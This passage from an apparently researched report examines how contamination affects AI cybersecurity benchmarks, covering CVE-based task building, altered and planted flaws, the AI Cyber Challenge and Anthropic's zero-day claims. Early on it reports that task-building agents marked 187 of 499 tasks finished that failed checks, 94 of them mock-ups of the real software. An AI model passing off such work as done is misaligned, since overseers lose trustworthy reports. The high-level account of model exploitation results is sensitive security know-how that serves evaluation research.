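Most candidate flaws never become test items. The first step in building CyberGym-E2E cut the pool of OSS-Fuzz flaws by about half, to roughly 1,400. Excluding those with failed builds, proofs of concept that did not behave as expected, or missing functional tests left about 800. After a human expert's review, 615 remained, around a fifth of the original pool. The most time-consuming step is checking that the tests cover the vulnerable code.

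Luo and colleagues automated most of the work with AI agents that start from a CVE entry, collect details from the web, set up the vulnerable software, and write the tests and a reference fix. The agents take 48 minutes on average, compared with the 5 to 24 hours that Zhu and colleagues needed by hand. But of 499 flaws from 2025 that the agents reported as finished, 187 failed a manual check. In 94 cases the agents had built a mock-up instead of using the real software, sometimes because the original was no longer available. In a follow-up, an AI judge with stricter instructions agreed with human reviewers on all 500 CVEs, so renewing benchmarks may soon need less human checking.

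Small samples are a harder problem to solve. On CyberGym-E2E, GPT-5.2 found and repaired a flaw in 21.7% of the pre-cutoff tasks and 13.0% of the post-cutoff ones. Shi and colleagues treat the two rates as indistinguishable (p = 0.19). Their p-values imply a post-cutoff group of about 46 flaws and a 95% interval for the gap of roughly −2 to +19 percentage points. As with GPT-4.1 on CyberGym, the sample is too small to rule out a large effect. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap was under one percentage point.

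Comparing models also takes more newly published flaws than most benchmark builders have. Gatti Pinheiro estimates that detecting a meaningful difference between models of the same family would require about 700 tasks, 35 times the number of flaws in the set. Differences between models from OpenAI and Poolside were statistically significant, with p-values from 0.015 to 0.040, but that calculation counts each flaw as three separate tasks, one for each version of the prompt. A model that understands a flaw is likely to do well on all three, so these p-values overstate the evidence.

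The difficulty of a renewed test also changes between editions. About 10% of LiveCVEBench's tasks involve AI software, such as the agent toolkit LangChain, which Luo and colleagues say earlier benchmarks lack. An edition from late 2026 would have a different mix of tasks. If one model scores 42% on the first edition and its successor scores 48% on the second, the successor may be better or the second edition may be easier.

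Rerunning older models on each new edition solves this in principle. A flaw published after the newest model's training cutoff was also published after any earlier cutoff, so the new edition can test all the models on equal terms. Cheng and colleagues did this on SCONE-bench with Anthropic models released over the previous year. Rerunning models adds to the cost and is possible only while the old models remain available. Shi and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3 Pro out of their date comparison because Google had deprecated it.

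### The 2026 surge in disclosures

New CVEs have become far more plentiful. Epoch AI's dataset has 17,223 for November 2026, up from 4,275 in January and 3,009 in November 2025. The first eleven months of 2026 had about 106,000, more than twice the total for 2025. According to a separate analysis by Epoch AI (2026), 21 major vendors and open-source projects published about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs in July, five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes some of the increase to AI making flaws easier to find, and says greater interest in looking for them may also have contributed.

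This would end the shortage if the number of candidates were the only constraint. If one candidate in five became a task, a 700-task benchmark would need about 3,500 candidates, about as many records as the CVE Program published in one week of November.

Most CVE entries are much poorer candidates for these benchmarks than OSS-Fuzz flaws because they lack a stored crashing input and a rerunnable program. Luo and colleagues had to filter out flaws in proprietary software, flaws that need particular hardware, and entries with too little technical detail. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* that many of the 2026 disclosures came from a handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink. Router firmware is awkward to run in a test environment, and flaws from one company's products are a weaker test of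 a model's general ability than the same number from different projects.

GitHub's advisory database is a better guide to the supply of usable items because it links to fix commits. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May, five times its normal monthly output, according to Pixee's *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week*. It still fell behind, as private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) likewise identifies people as the bottleneck, because AI can find flaws faster than analysts can verify and coordinate them.

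Many more flaws have yet to be published. Anthropic has reported over 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with Claude Mythos Preview, but VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) traced only 126 published CVEs to them. As these flaws become public, they could supply new tests for some time. They would be less suitable for testing Anthropic's own models, because the company knew about the flaws before publication and could have trained models on its records of them. Outsiders could not detect this from public dates, though no public evidence shows that Anthropic has done so.

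The surge makes it practical to build a test from a few weeks of disclosures and use it before it expires. But the shorter the collection period, the more the fix date matters. If fixes are published 19 days before their CVEs, selecting by CVE date over a 30-day period would leave about 63% of the set exposed.

### Do flaws found by AI make a biased test?

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is changing which types of vulnerability people discover. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that half of the flaws Google identified as likely AI discoveries allowed remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on a computer over a network, compared with 26% of other CVEs. It also reports that Google rated 58% of the likely AI discoveries as medium-risk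 and 39% as low-risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the other flaws.

Google attributes much of this to researchers' tendency to point AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning software broadly, so the figures do not show that AI is especially good at finding dangerous flaws. A benchmark drawn from 2026 disclosures would still contain a different mixture of vulnerabilities from one drawn from 2023, even if both used the same selection rules.

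The greater worry for a test of finding flaws is that every AI-found flaw is one that some AI system could find. If a model finds 80% of AI-found flaws and 40% of others, raising the share of AI-found flaws in the test from 5% to 50% lifts its overall score from 42% to 60% with no change in the model. These rates are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones on a common benchmark.

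The share of AI-found flaws is nearly as uncertain. VulnCheck attributes 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery, equivalent to about 3% of the CVEs in Epoch AI's data for the first half of 2026. Google says public data undercounts such discoveries because finders don't have to disclose which tools they used. The true share in late 2026 could be much higher. The 2025 average of about 4,000 disclosures a month would account for less than a quarter of the CVEs published in November 2026. Some of the increase must have other causes, and Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* points out that disclosures were already accelerating before AI.

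AI scanning can also make a post-cutoff benchmark harder. Once maintainers have scanned a project with AI and repaired what it found, the remaining flaws are the ones AI missed. If a person later finds one of these flaws, it makes a harder test item than the same project would have yielded in 2023. Whether the benchmark becomes easier or harder as AI spreads therefore depends on how many of its flaws come from AI scans and how many from people searching code that AI has already checked.

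Benchmark builders can reduce the problem by recording who found each flaw and with what tools, reporting results separately by how the flaws were found, and leaving out flaws discovered by the model being tested or closely related models. The bias is less direct in tests of patching and exploitation, because a flaw that AI can find may still be hard to repair or exploit.

Building tasks automatically introduces a similar bias, even when people found the flaws. LiveCVEBench includes a CVE only if agents based on Claude can reproduce it and write a working fix, and two Claude models hold the top places on the benchmark. Those agents had the CVE's references and web access, while the tested models had only a bug report, so a Claude model can still fail a task that the agents completed. But the benchmark excludes any flaw that was too difficult for Claude even with full documentation, though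 another model might have solved it.

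## Tests on private, altered and planted vulnerabilities

A tester who does not want to depend on publication dates can use code that has never been public, disguise public code so that a model does not recognise it, or write new flaws and insert them into real software.

### Private code

In a private test, the source code, the flaw and the fix all stay inside one organisation. This protects against contamination better than a secret benchmark built from old CVEs does, because the answers to those are already online. The Teamscale test used this design, and all five models did worse on it than on public Java code.

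Outsiders cannot check whether a private test's answer key is right, whether its flaws are unusually hard, or whether the tester left out awkward cases. Errors in answer keys are common enough for this to matter. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) cites a study of widely used vulnerability datasets that found 20% to 71% of the labels inaccurate. Finding these errors required access to the data.

Private tests also cover a narrow range of projects, because few companies will share their source code and a list of its past security bugs. A test usually covers one firm's products and includes only the flaws that the firm found.

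Testing a commercial model also means sending the code to its provider. An agent passes the files it reads to the model, so the provider may receive the faulty function, the agent's analysis and a working proof of concept. The contract may forbid the provider to keep this material or train on it, but the tester has no practical way to check. If the firm's programmers use AI coding assistants, a provider may have received parts of the code before the test began. Angulo and colleagues let testers answer "unknown" when reporting whether a closed model has seen their test. Running an open-weight model on the tester's own computers avoids the problem, but rules out the strongest models.

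*VEX-Bench* (2026) keeps only the answers private. Agents judge whether a known flaw in a third-party component is exploitable in the program that uses it. The code is public, but security experts wrote the answers themselves, so an agent can read about the flaw online without finding the verdict. The researchers removed the version history and found no meaningful evidence that public discussions of the code changes revealed the answers. This method relies on asking a new question, so it would not work for a patching task, where the maintainers have already published the answer.

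### Altering public code

Compagna, whose audit of AI-written code found many recalled fixes, suggests renaming identifiers, restructuring modules and changing comments so that a model no longer recognises a project. Here is an invented function that looks up a colour in an image's palette:

```c
/* Return colour number i from the palette. */
int get_colour(const struct palette *p, unsigned i)
{
    if (i > p->count)
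        return -1;
    return p->colours[i];
}
```

An altered version could look like this:

```c
/* Fetch one entry. */
static int too_big(unsigned k, unsigned n)
{
    return k > n;
}

int fetch(const struct table *t, unsigned k)
{
    return too_big(k, t->n) ? -1 : t->items[k];
}
```

A palette with 16 colours numbers them 0 to 15. Both versions reject colour 17 but accept colour 16, and so read just past the end of the list. Replacing `>` with `>=` fixes both. A model that has memorised a fix to `get_colour` can no longer find the function by name, though it may still recognise a very common mistake.

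The alteration must not remove the flaw. A programmer tidying this code might accidentally repair it by writing the check as `k < n`. *Beyond True or False* (2026) judged automatic alteration of real CVEs impractical for this reason and altered small artificial programs instead. In *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), an obfuscation tool broke three programs so badly that the proof of concept never reached the vulnerable code. Text that accompanies the code needs editing too. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) had to check 150 programming questions by hand after renaming variables, because the questions could mention the old names.

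In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test on altered versions of real software. They collected 21 kinds of edit that programmers commonly make, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and had an AI agent apply them to projects from CyberGym. They rebuilt each altered program, ran its own tests, compared its behaviour with the original's on inputs from 48 hours of fuzzing, and confirmed that the known proof of concept still worked. They also reset the files' modification dates so that an agent couldn't use them to find the edits.

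The agents received no description of the flaw and could read the code but not run it. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, testing 13 model configurations on 16 small Python hacking puzzles. The table shows success rates from both experiments.

| Study | Alteration | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Comments removed | 63.3% | 53.3% |
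| | Unused code inserted | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| | Identifiers renamed | 63.3% | 30.0% |
| | One natural edit, average of 21 kinds | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| | Three natural edits combined | 63.3% | 20.0% |
| Honarvar and colleagues, average of all models | Identifiers renamed | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| | Unused code and comments inserted | 98.0% | 64.0% |
| | Both of these | 98.0% | 55.7% |
| | Obfuscation tool | 98.0% | 28.4% |

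In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the natural edits lowered the average success rate across nine pairings of model and agent program from 32.8% to 19.1%. Six artificial edits of the kind used in earlier research, including the first three in the table, lowered it to 26.9%.

The sample is small. The published rates are consistent with ten tasks run three times each, and the researchers chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved. This choice favours the original code, because a version that an agent happened to solve will tend to look easier than its variants. But on eight other tasks picked at random, the same agent's success rate fell from 66.7% to 36.6%, so selection does not explain the drop.

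### Lost recall or confusion

Altering code can make it harder to understand, and several results suggest that this was the main reason the score fell from 63% to 37%. The drop is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the score came from memory.

Zhu and colleagues first noticed the problem in unaltered software. In the networking library Mongoose, two neighbouring commits contain the same flaw and do the same thing, but the later one moves a step into a separate function. The agent found the flaw in the earlier version, but in the later one it followed false leads until its budget ran out. Both versions are public, so the difference isn't obviously due to the agent remembering one and not the other. It could be due to chance, since the agent succeeded in only 63% of runs even on the chosen originals.

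The renaming results are more informative. New names picked by an AI agent were more misleading than names produced by a fixed rule, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that the agent's names confused the tested agent more. That would suggest renaming does more than prevent recognition, because any unfamiliar name should prevent recognition as well as a misleading one.

In another experiment, the tested agent could first rewrite the altered code to make it clearer. When the researchers told it which kind of edit they had used, it regained 25.9 points on the artificial edits but only 3.5 on the natural ones. This also suggests that the agent had trouble understanding the altered code, though an agent that restores meaningful names might be remembering the original ones.

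In the puzzle experiment, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the limit on how much text the model could process. Agents made nearly twice as many tool calls on the puzzles with inserted code, mostly to search for the relevant parts. There is no sign that the inserted code stopped them from recalling a remembered answer. Renaming barely affected the agents, perhaps because a model can read a whole puzzle at once and relies less on names than it would in a codebase with hundreds of thousands of lines.

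A small drop is therefore easier to interpret than a large one. If an alteration prevents recognition and the score hardly changes, recall of that code probably contributed little. In *CheckerBench*, renaming nearly eliminated recognition of the exact CVE but hardly changed the success rate. The puzzle result is weaker evidence, because the prompts stayed the same and could still have been recognisable, and because the researchers had chosen puzzles that models could easily solve anyway.

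Separating the two effects requires a comparison with a model, or a set of flaws, that had no exposure. If O and A are the scores on original and altered code, then:

lost recall ≈ (O − A) for exposed − (O − A) for unexposed

The drop in score on flaws absent from a model's training data measures how much the edits confuse it. Subtracting that from the drop on flaws it was exposed to estimates the part due to memory. If the score fell by 25 points on flaws published before the training cutoff and by 20 on later ones, recall would account for about five points, provided the edits were equally confusing in both groups. *RustMizan* made a similar comparison by testing each model before and after deliberately training it on the answers. Outsiders cannot do that with a commercial model, but they could apply the same edits to old and new flaws. Zhu and colleagues do not report separate results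 for the two groups.

The size of the drop in performance on altered code also does not show which model has memorised more. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found that a model little affected by altered code in one agent program or codebase can be the most affected in another.

### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

A planted flaw is new, so no advisory or fix for it exists when the test begins. The largest test of this kind is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA (2024) reports that the systems at the 2024 semifinal found 22 planted flaws, patched 15 of them, and found one real bug in the database SQLite3.

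*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2025 final, which seven teams reached. Each system ran for about 143 hours with a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java, in real projects such as curl and Wireshark. To avoid contamination, they wrote most of the flaws by hand, using old, publicly known vulnerabilities as inspiration. A few were real flaws that nobody had yet reported.

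According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The announcement originally listed 70 planted flaws, for a discovery rate of 77%, but DARPA later corrected the total. The teams also found 18 real flaws, though Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects, with 12 of them patched.

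The 86% does not measure what language models can find. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the same software, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The organisers had deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find because they wanted to test patching. The teams found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of this advantage. But for 15 of the 22, the challenge gave the system a diff of 163 to 1,407 changed lines that contained the flaw. Only the other seven required searching the whole codebase.

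The main advantage of planting flaws is that the total is known. No comparable percentage can be calculated for real flaws, because nobody knows how many the projects contained.

### How natural planted flaws are

Some of the planted flaws would look odd in real software. Zhang and colleagues describe three as backdoors in the style of hacking puzzles, labelled with the word "flag", which a system could repair by deleting. Two flaws in curl that no team found sat behind encryption or similar scrambling of the input. Five of the flaws in the networking tool shadowsocks were the same mistake repeated within one function. Many of the real flaws were plain failures such as running out of memory.

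Modeling a planted flaw on an old one makes it more natural but reintroduces some contamination. The challenge for the Java logging library Log4j started from code dated July 2013 and added an expression-injection flaw. The flaw closely resembles Log4Shell, the Log4j vulnerability disclosed in 2021, so training data about Log4Shell would show a model what to look for. Five teams also brought collections of test inputs, mostly from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz and GitHub. Inputs that triggered an old flaw might come close to triggering a new flaw modeled on it.

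Artificial flaws can be far less realistic than these. In the Juliet Test Suite, a US government collection of more than 80,000 small test programs, the file names include the type of flaw. Korda and Evron cite research in which detection accuracy averaged 10.5% higher on artificial datasets such as Juliet than on real-world ones.

Anyone who has the public original can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. During the competition, systems could reach only the contest server, the language models and the components needed to build the software, so they could not download the original. A copy stored beforehand would get around this restriction, and a model's memory of the code might too. A model that can recite a passage of public code, as Claude Fable 5 sometimes can, may notice an extra or missing line, which would help it find a flaw it has never seen.

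Testers can hide a planted flaw among many harmless edits, so that comparing the code with the original shows thousands of differences. Altered code needs the same protection, because an agent that identifies the project and obtains a repaired copy can work out where the flaw is.

### Comparing the three designs

| Design | Protection against recall | Realism | Cost | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
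| Private code | Strong until the code leaks or a provider trains on it | High, but for very few products | Low for a firm with good records, prohibitive for most others | Poor, since outsiders cannot see the test |
| Altered code | Partial, since common patterns and recognisable features remain | Natural flaws, sometimes in unnatural code | Moderate, as software can make the edits but someone must check them | Good if the testers publish the altered code |
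| Planted flaws | Strong for the flaw itself, weaker if it imitates an old one | Depends on the author's skill | High, because experts write each flaw | Good after release |

Testing on altered code adds model fees because each variant needs its own runs. Zhu and colleagues put their fees at about $10,000, even using only a small subset of CyberGym. Planting flaws involves work beyond writing them. Zhang and colleagues spent two person-weeks checking by hand the patches from two simple agents, and found that 38% of the Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check were wrong.

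DARPA promised to release the competition's challenges. Others will then be able to repeat the test, but models trained after the release could recall the 63 planted flaws instead of finding them. A tester could instead keep the flaws secret while the test is in use, let an independent auditor inspect them, and publish everything once a new set is ready.

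## What the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities shows

Like a planted flaw, a real flaw that nobody has found yet has no advisory, patch or exploit that a model could have memorized. It also looks natural, because nobody invented it. Anthropic relied on such flaws, known as zero-days, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model had come close to the top score on most of the company's security benchmarks, and it had referred to published walkthroughs for a few known flaws, such as CVE-2024-1086. Carlini and colleagues therefore turned to zero-days, arguing that a model's discovery of one "must be genuine".

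### The argument and its premises

If nobody knew about a flaw before a model found it, no record of it existed that could have been in the training data. The model therefore must have found the flaw in some way other than recalling a record.

The last step is sound as long as the model could not look up the answer. Anthropic's containers had no internet access, and an unknown flaw has no fix to look up.

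The first step assumes that nobody knew about the flaw before the model found it, which is more than the argument needs. If criminals or an intelligence agency had known about it for years and kept it secret, the model would not be the first to find it, but it still could not have learned about it from public data. Whether the model could have recalled the flaw depends only on whether a trace of it was available to the model's developer before training ended.

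The second step is the weakest. People can discuss a bug in public without realizing it is a security risk, and programmers may have fixed the same mistake in a related project. In both cases the flaw is new to the maintainers, but the training data may contain much of the answer.

Even if all three steps hold, they show only that the model did not recall a record of this particular flaw. It may still have drawn on training data about similar flaws.

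### Anthropic's discoveries

Carlini and colleagues used the same simple procedure for each project. They gave the model the source code, a running copy of the program, and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated. They read the code, tested their suspicions on the running program, and, if they found a bug, wrote a report with a proof of concept. A final agent checked whether the report was real and important.

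The oldest flaw reported was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It dates from 1998, when the developers added a feature that helps network connections recover from lost data. An attacker could use the flaw to crash a machine remotely. The code checked only one end of a range of data, which is normally harmless. The model identified an arithmetic overflow elsewhere in the same code that made the omission dangerous. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

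The flaw in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video, was 16 years old. Researchers have written whole papers on how to fuzz such software. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when a programmer reorganised the code. Several hundred runs, costing about $10,000, found this flaw and several others. Carlini and colleagues do not rate the 16-year-old flaw as critical, because an attacker would probably struggle to turn it into a working exploit.

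Both cases fit the argument well. Many people had examined these projects, and a published report of either flaw would probably have led to a fix. The faulty code had been public for so long that it was very likely in the model's training data, but as ordinary working code with nothing marking it as wrong.

The age of a flaw is weaker evidence that it was hard to find. Carlini and colleagues make this point about a third discovery, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Some old flaws may have survived because people skip files they assume somebody has already checked, and an AI agent can check those files.

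A broader test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. It graded the worst crash in each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control of what the program does next. Claude Mythos Preview reached tier 1 or 2 in 595 cases, tier 3 or 4 in a handful, and tier 5 on ten separate targets.

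This is a fairer comparison between models than a list of notable finds, because each model had the same software and the same number of runs. It is weaker evidence that the bugs are new, because the grade depends on the severity of the crash, and a model scores equally well with a bug that somebody has already reported. Anthropic describes the ten tier 5 targets as fully patched, which rules out flaws with an available fix but not unfixed flaws that are already public, such as those disclosed under OSS-Fuzz's 90-day rule.

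Discovery counts also depend on how much effort the searchers spend and which software they select, so they are not success rates.

### The Firefox 147 test

Anthropic also used one set of discoveries to test exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6 had searched nearly 6,000 C++ files from the Firefox browser, and Anthropic sent Firefox's developer, Mozilla, 112 reports, all of which described real bugs. Most of the fixes shipped in Firefox 148 and the rest were due in later releases, according to The Hacker News (2026).

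Anthropic then gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities it had found and asked it to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. The company ran this test several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000, and the model succeeded twice.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a standardised version. The model receives crashes from Firefox 147, sorted into 50 categories, and makes five attempts from each category, 250 in all. The target is the browser's JavaScript engine without the sandbox and other defences that protect a real user. To succeed, the model must run code that copies a secret to another folder. Carlini and colleagues report 181 working exploits for Mythos Preview and partial control in 29 more attempts. If these come from the same 250 attempts, the success rate was 72%.

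Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two bugs, whichever category the model had started from. Anthropic ran a second version without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview again beat the older models. Overall, it exploited four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and unreliably. This still looks like a large improvement in skill, but the increase from two successes to 181 exaggerates its breadth.

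Going by the reported dates, the flaws were not public before Mythos Preview's knowledge cutoff, so its training data should not have included accounts of them. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a documentation page from AWS, which hosts the model, gives the cutoff as December 2025. Opus 4.6 found the flaws over about two weeks in January 2026, according to the news aggregator Particle News, and Firefox 148 came out on 24 February.

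The evidence is not conclusive, because a few of Mozilla's fixes could have entered the last stages of training if Anthropic used recent material there. Those fixes usually reach Mozilla's public repository some weeks before a release, and Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February, the day of the Firefox release. Anthropic has implied only that the training data ended before 21 March 2026, by describing a mathematics contest held that weekend as later than the cutoff.

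Seeing a fix would probably have helped little, since the prompt already contained the crashes. A finished exploit would have helped much more, but Opus 4.6 had written the only two known at the time, and Anthropic kept them private.

The same test is harder to interpret for later models. Anthropic still reports Firefox 147 results for Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released after the fixes and news coverage were public. The model's score is free of contamination only if its training data ended before that material was published.

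### CyberGym's zero-days

CyberGym led to the discovery of 34 zero-days in two ways. The first group emerged by accident when Wang and colleagues took the 759 inputs that had crashed the repaired program as well as the faulty one, and ran them on the latest version of each program. Only 35 still caused a crash. After tracing the causes by hand and removing duplicates, the researchers found nine unreported flaws, which had existed for at least 969 days on average.

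The other 25 came from a deliberate search. Agents running GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 examined the latest versions of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, with no description of any flaw. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which exposed 7 distinct zero-days, and GPT-5 caused 56, which exposed 22. Both models found four of the same zero-days. By the time of the paper, maintainers had patched ten of the 34 flaws, and four had CVE identifiers.

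These discoveries show that even 2025 models could find flaws for which no answer had been published. Because GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4.1 on the benchmark, Wang and colleagues infer that CyberGym is "a reliable proxy" for what agents can do in the real world.

Two models are far too few to show whether benchmark rank is related to the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities. Even if it were unrelated, the benchmark and discovery rankings would agree half the time by chance. With *n* models and no ties, the chance of complete agreement is 1/*n*!, which is 1 in 120 for five models.

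The benchmark ranking also depends on reasoning effort, since GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 only with high effort. The search used high effort too, so the comparison is fair, but anyone relying on GPT-5's score with minimal reasoning would have predicted the wrong winner.

Anthropic's results allow a second, rough check, because the company ran three of its models both on CyberGym and on the 7,000 entry points.

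| Model | CyberGym score | Crashes at tiers 1 and 2 | Crashes at tiers 3 and 4 | Full control (tier 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | About 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | 595 | A handful | 10 |

The order is again consistent, with the two older models nearly level on both tests and Mythos Preview ahead. But the size of its lead differs greatly. Its CyberGym score is about a quarter higher than that of Opus 4.6, while it caused more than twice as many crashes and was the only model to gain full control. A maximum score of 100% limits how far a strong model can lead on a benchmark. CyberGym may therefore rank models correctly but be a poor measure of how much more one of them would find.

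Agreement between the rankings would not rule out contamination either. If memorization added ten points to every model's score, the order would stay the same, but the scores would overstate the models' skill.

### Knowledge of similar flaws

When a model finds a zero-day, it cannot be recalling a record of that flaw. It may still be recalling a specific similar flaw, or using a general sense of which mistakes programmers make.

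In variant analysis, security researchers start from a fixed flaw and search for others like it, in the same program or elsewhere. The programmer may have repeated the mistake, or a hurried fix may have missed a related case.

In November 2024, Google's Project Zero and DeepMind teams described how their AI agent, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable memory error in the database SQLite. They had given the agent recent changes to SQLite, each with its commit message and diff, and asked it to look for related problems that remained in the current code. SQLite's developers fixed the error on the day they received the report, before the flawed code had appeared in an official release.

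The SQLite flaw was a zero-day, so the agent could not have remembered it. But the agent's prompt included a published change that pointed towards the flaw, and the search started from there. A model that remembers thousands of old fixes could use them as clues in the same way without leaving any visible sign.

Carlini and colleagues list "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" among the reasons why language models are good at finding flaws. They also say that the exploitation techniques Mythos Preview used are well known, even where the flaws and the way it combined them are new. The same seems true of the discoveries themselves. The two parts of the OpenBSD flaw, a check on only one end of a range and an arithmetic overflow, are both textbook mistakes, and the difficulty was in noticing what they did together.

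Human experts also depend on this kind of knowledge. They study old vulnerabilities for years, and much of what they find is a known mistake in a new place. Attackers reuse known mistakes too. Project Zero counted 41 zero-days detected in use by attackers in 2022 and judged 17 of them to be variants of previously reported flaws. Since we treat this knowledge as expertise in people, it would be odd to treat it as contamination in a model.

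A model's success at finding zero-days that resemble published flaws is weak evidence that it can find unfamiliar ones. A tester could measure the difference by checking whether each zero-day resembles a published flaw, then comparing the model's results on those that do and those that don't.

Exploits for known flaws can occasionally provide evidence of originality too. Cheng and colleagues describe ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for 41 patched flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine. One of these flaws, CVE-2023-6702, already had public exploits, but they worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview wrote one that used a different method and worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, who helped build the benchmark, had privately discussed that method with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee knew of no public information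 about it. The evidence depends on one expert's knowledge of what is public, but it shows that a model exposed to a flaw can still find a solution it did not recall.

### When a new flaw is not new

Some apparent discoveries were already known, and duplicate reports are the most common case. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined the public ledger in which Anthropic tracks the flaws its models find. Among the findings whose details were public, 18 had been patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, also describes an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

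Duplicates of this kind reduce the finder's credit, but most are weak evidence of recall. An agent working on the latest code would not normally find a flaw that the maintainers had already fixed, so they probably patched it while the finding was waiting for review, and two searchers probably found it independently. Recall is possible only if the other report was public before the model's training cutoff.

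Published totals are a poor guide to how many findings are new. Anthropic (2026) states on its disclosure dashboard that outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by 2 November, or 94.2%. The confirmed findings include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many reported findings had turned out to duplicate the company's own findings, and it had withdrawn some others.

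A bug can also be public without being labeled a security issue. Carlini and colleagues mention a Linux kernel bug that an automated fuzzer found in November 2024. The fuzzer classified it as an invalid read because the fuzzer's checks stop at the first bad memory access. The program then wrote to the same invalid location, which is much more useful to an attacker. The bug had already been fixed when Mythos Preview worked on it, and Anthropic counted it as an N-day. If it had not been fixed, a model that pointed out the invalid write might have seemed to discover a serious new vulnerability, even though the faulty function and the cause of the bug were already public.

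The hardest cases to notice are those where one project fixed a flaw and another never copied the fix. The FreeBSD flaw appears to be one. It let an attacker take over a file server remotely, and Mythos Preview found and exploited it without human help after the initial request. The faulty code copied part of an incoming message into a fixed space without checking that it would fit. According to Anthropic's record of the finding, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, the code entered FreeBSD in November 2008. More than a year earlier, the developers of MIT Kerberos, a widely used login system, had fixed the same kind of overflow in the corresponding function of their own software (CVE-2007-3999).

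A model could therefore have read about a flaw very similar to the FreeBSD one. No public evidence shows that it used this knowledge, and it may not have needed to, since comparing the size of the space with the longest permitted message is enough to reveal the mistake. Human reviewers had access to the same Kerberos advisory and missed the FreeBSD flaw for 17 years. Nicholas Carlini told the FreeBSD developers that the flaw felt "like something that would have been caught". The discovery is still real and useful, but it is weaker evidence than the OpenBSD discovery that a model can find unfamiliar flaws.

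### How researchers check novelty

Nobody can prove that a flaw has never been described anywhere, so researchers rely on several partial checks. Running the proof of concept on the latest version shows whether the flaw is still there, which eliminates most old bugs, as it did in CyberGym. Comparing root causes removes duplicates. Maintainers can say whether they knew about the problem, and a new CVE with a credit is reasonable evidence that they did not. In the commit that fixed the FreeBSD flaw, *rpcsec_gss* (2026), the developer markj credited Carlini with reporting it.

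To test whether a model recalled a flaw, researchers also need to search bug trackers, mailing lists and related projects for anything that would have revealed it before the model's cutoff. A maintainer's word that the flaw was new is not enough. The FreeBSD developers, for example, could honestly say that the flaw was new to them if they didn't know about the Kerberos fix.

Anthropic also publishes cryptographic commitments, because it cannot show unpatched flaws to outsiders. A hash function H turns any document *d* into a short code, H(*d*). Nobody can feasibly recover the document from the code or find a second document that gives the same code. A company can publish H(*d*) while the flaw described in *d* is secret, then release *d* after the fix. Anyone can then check that *d* produces the published code.

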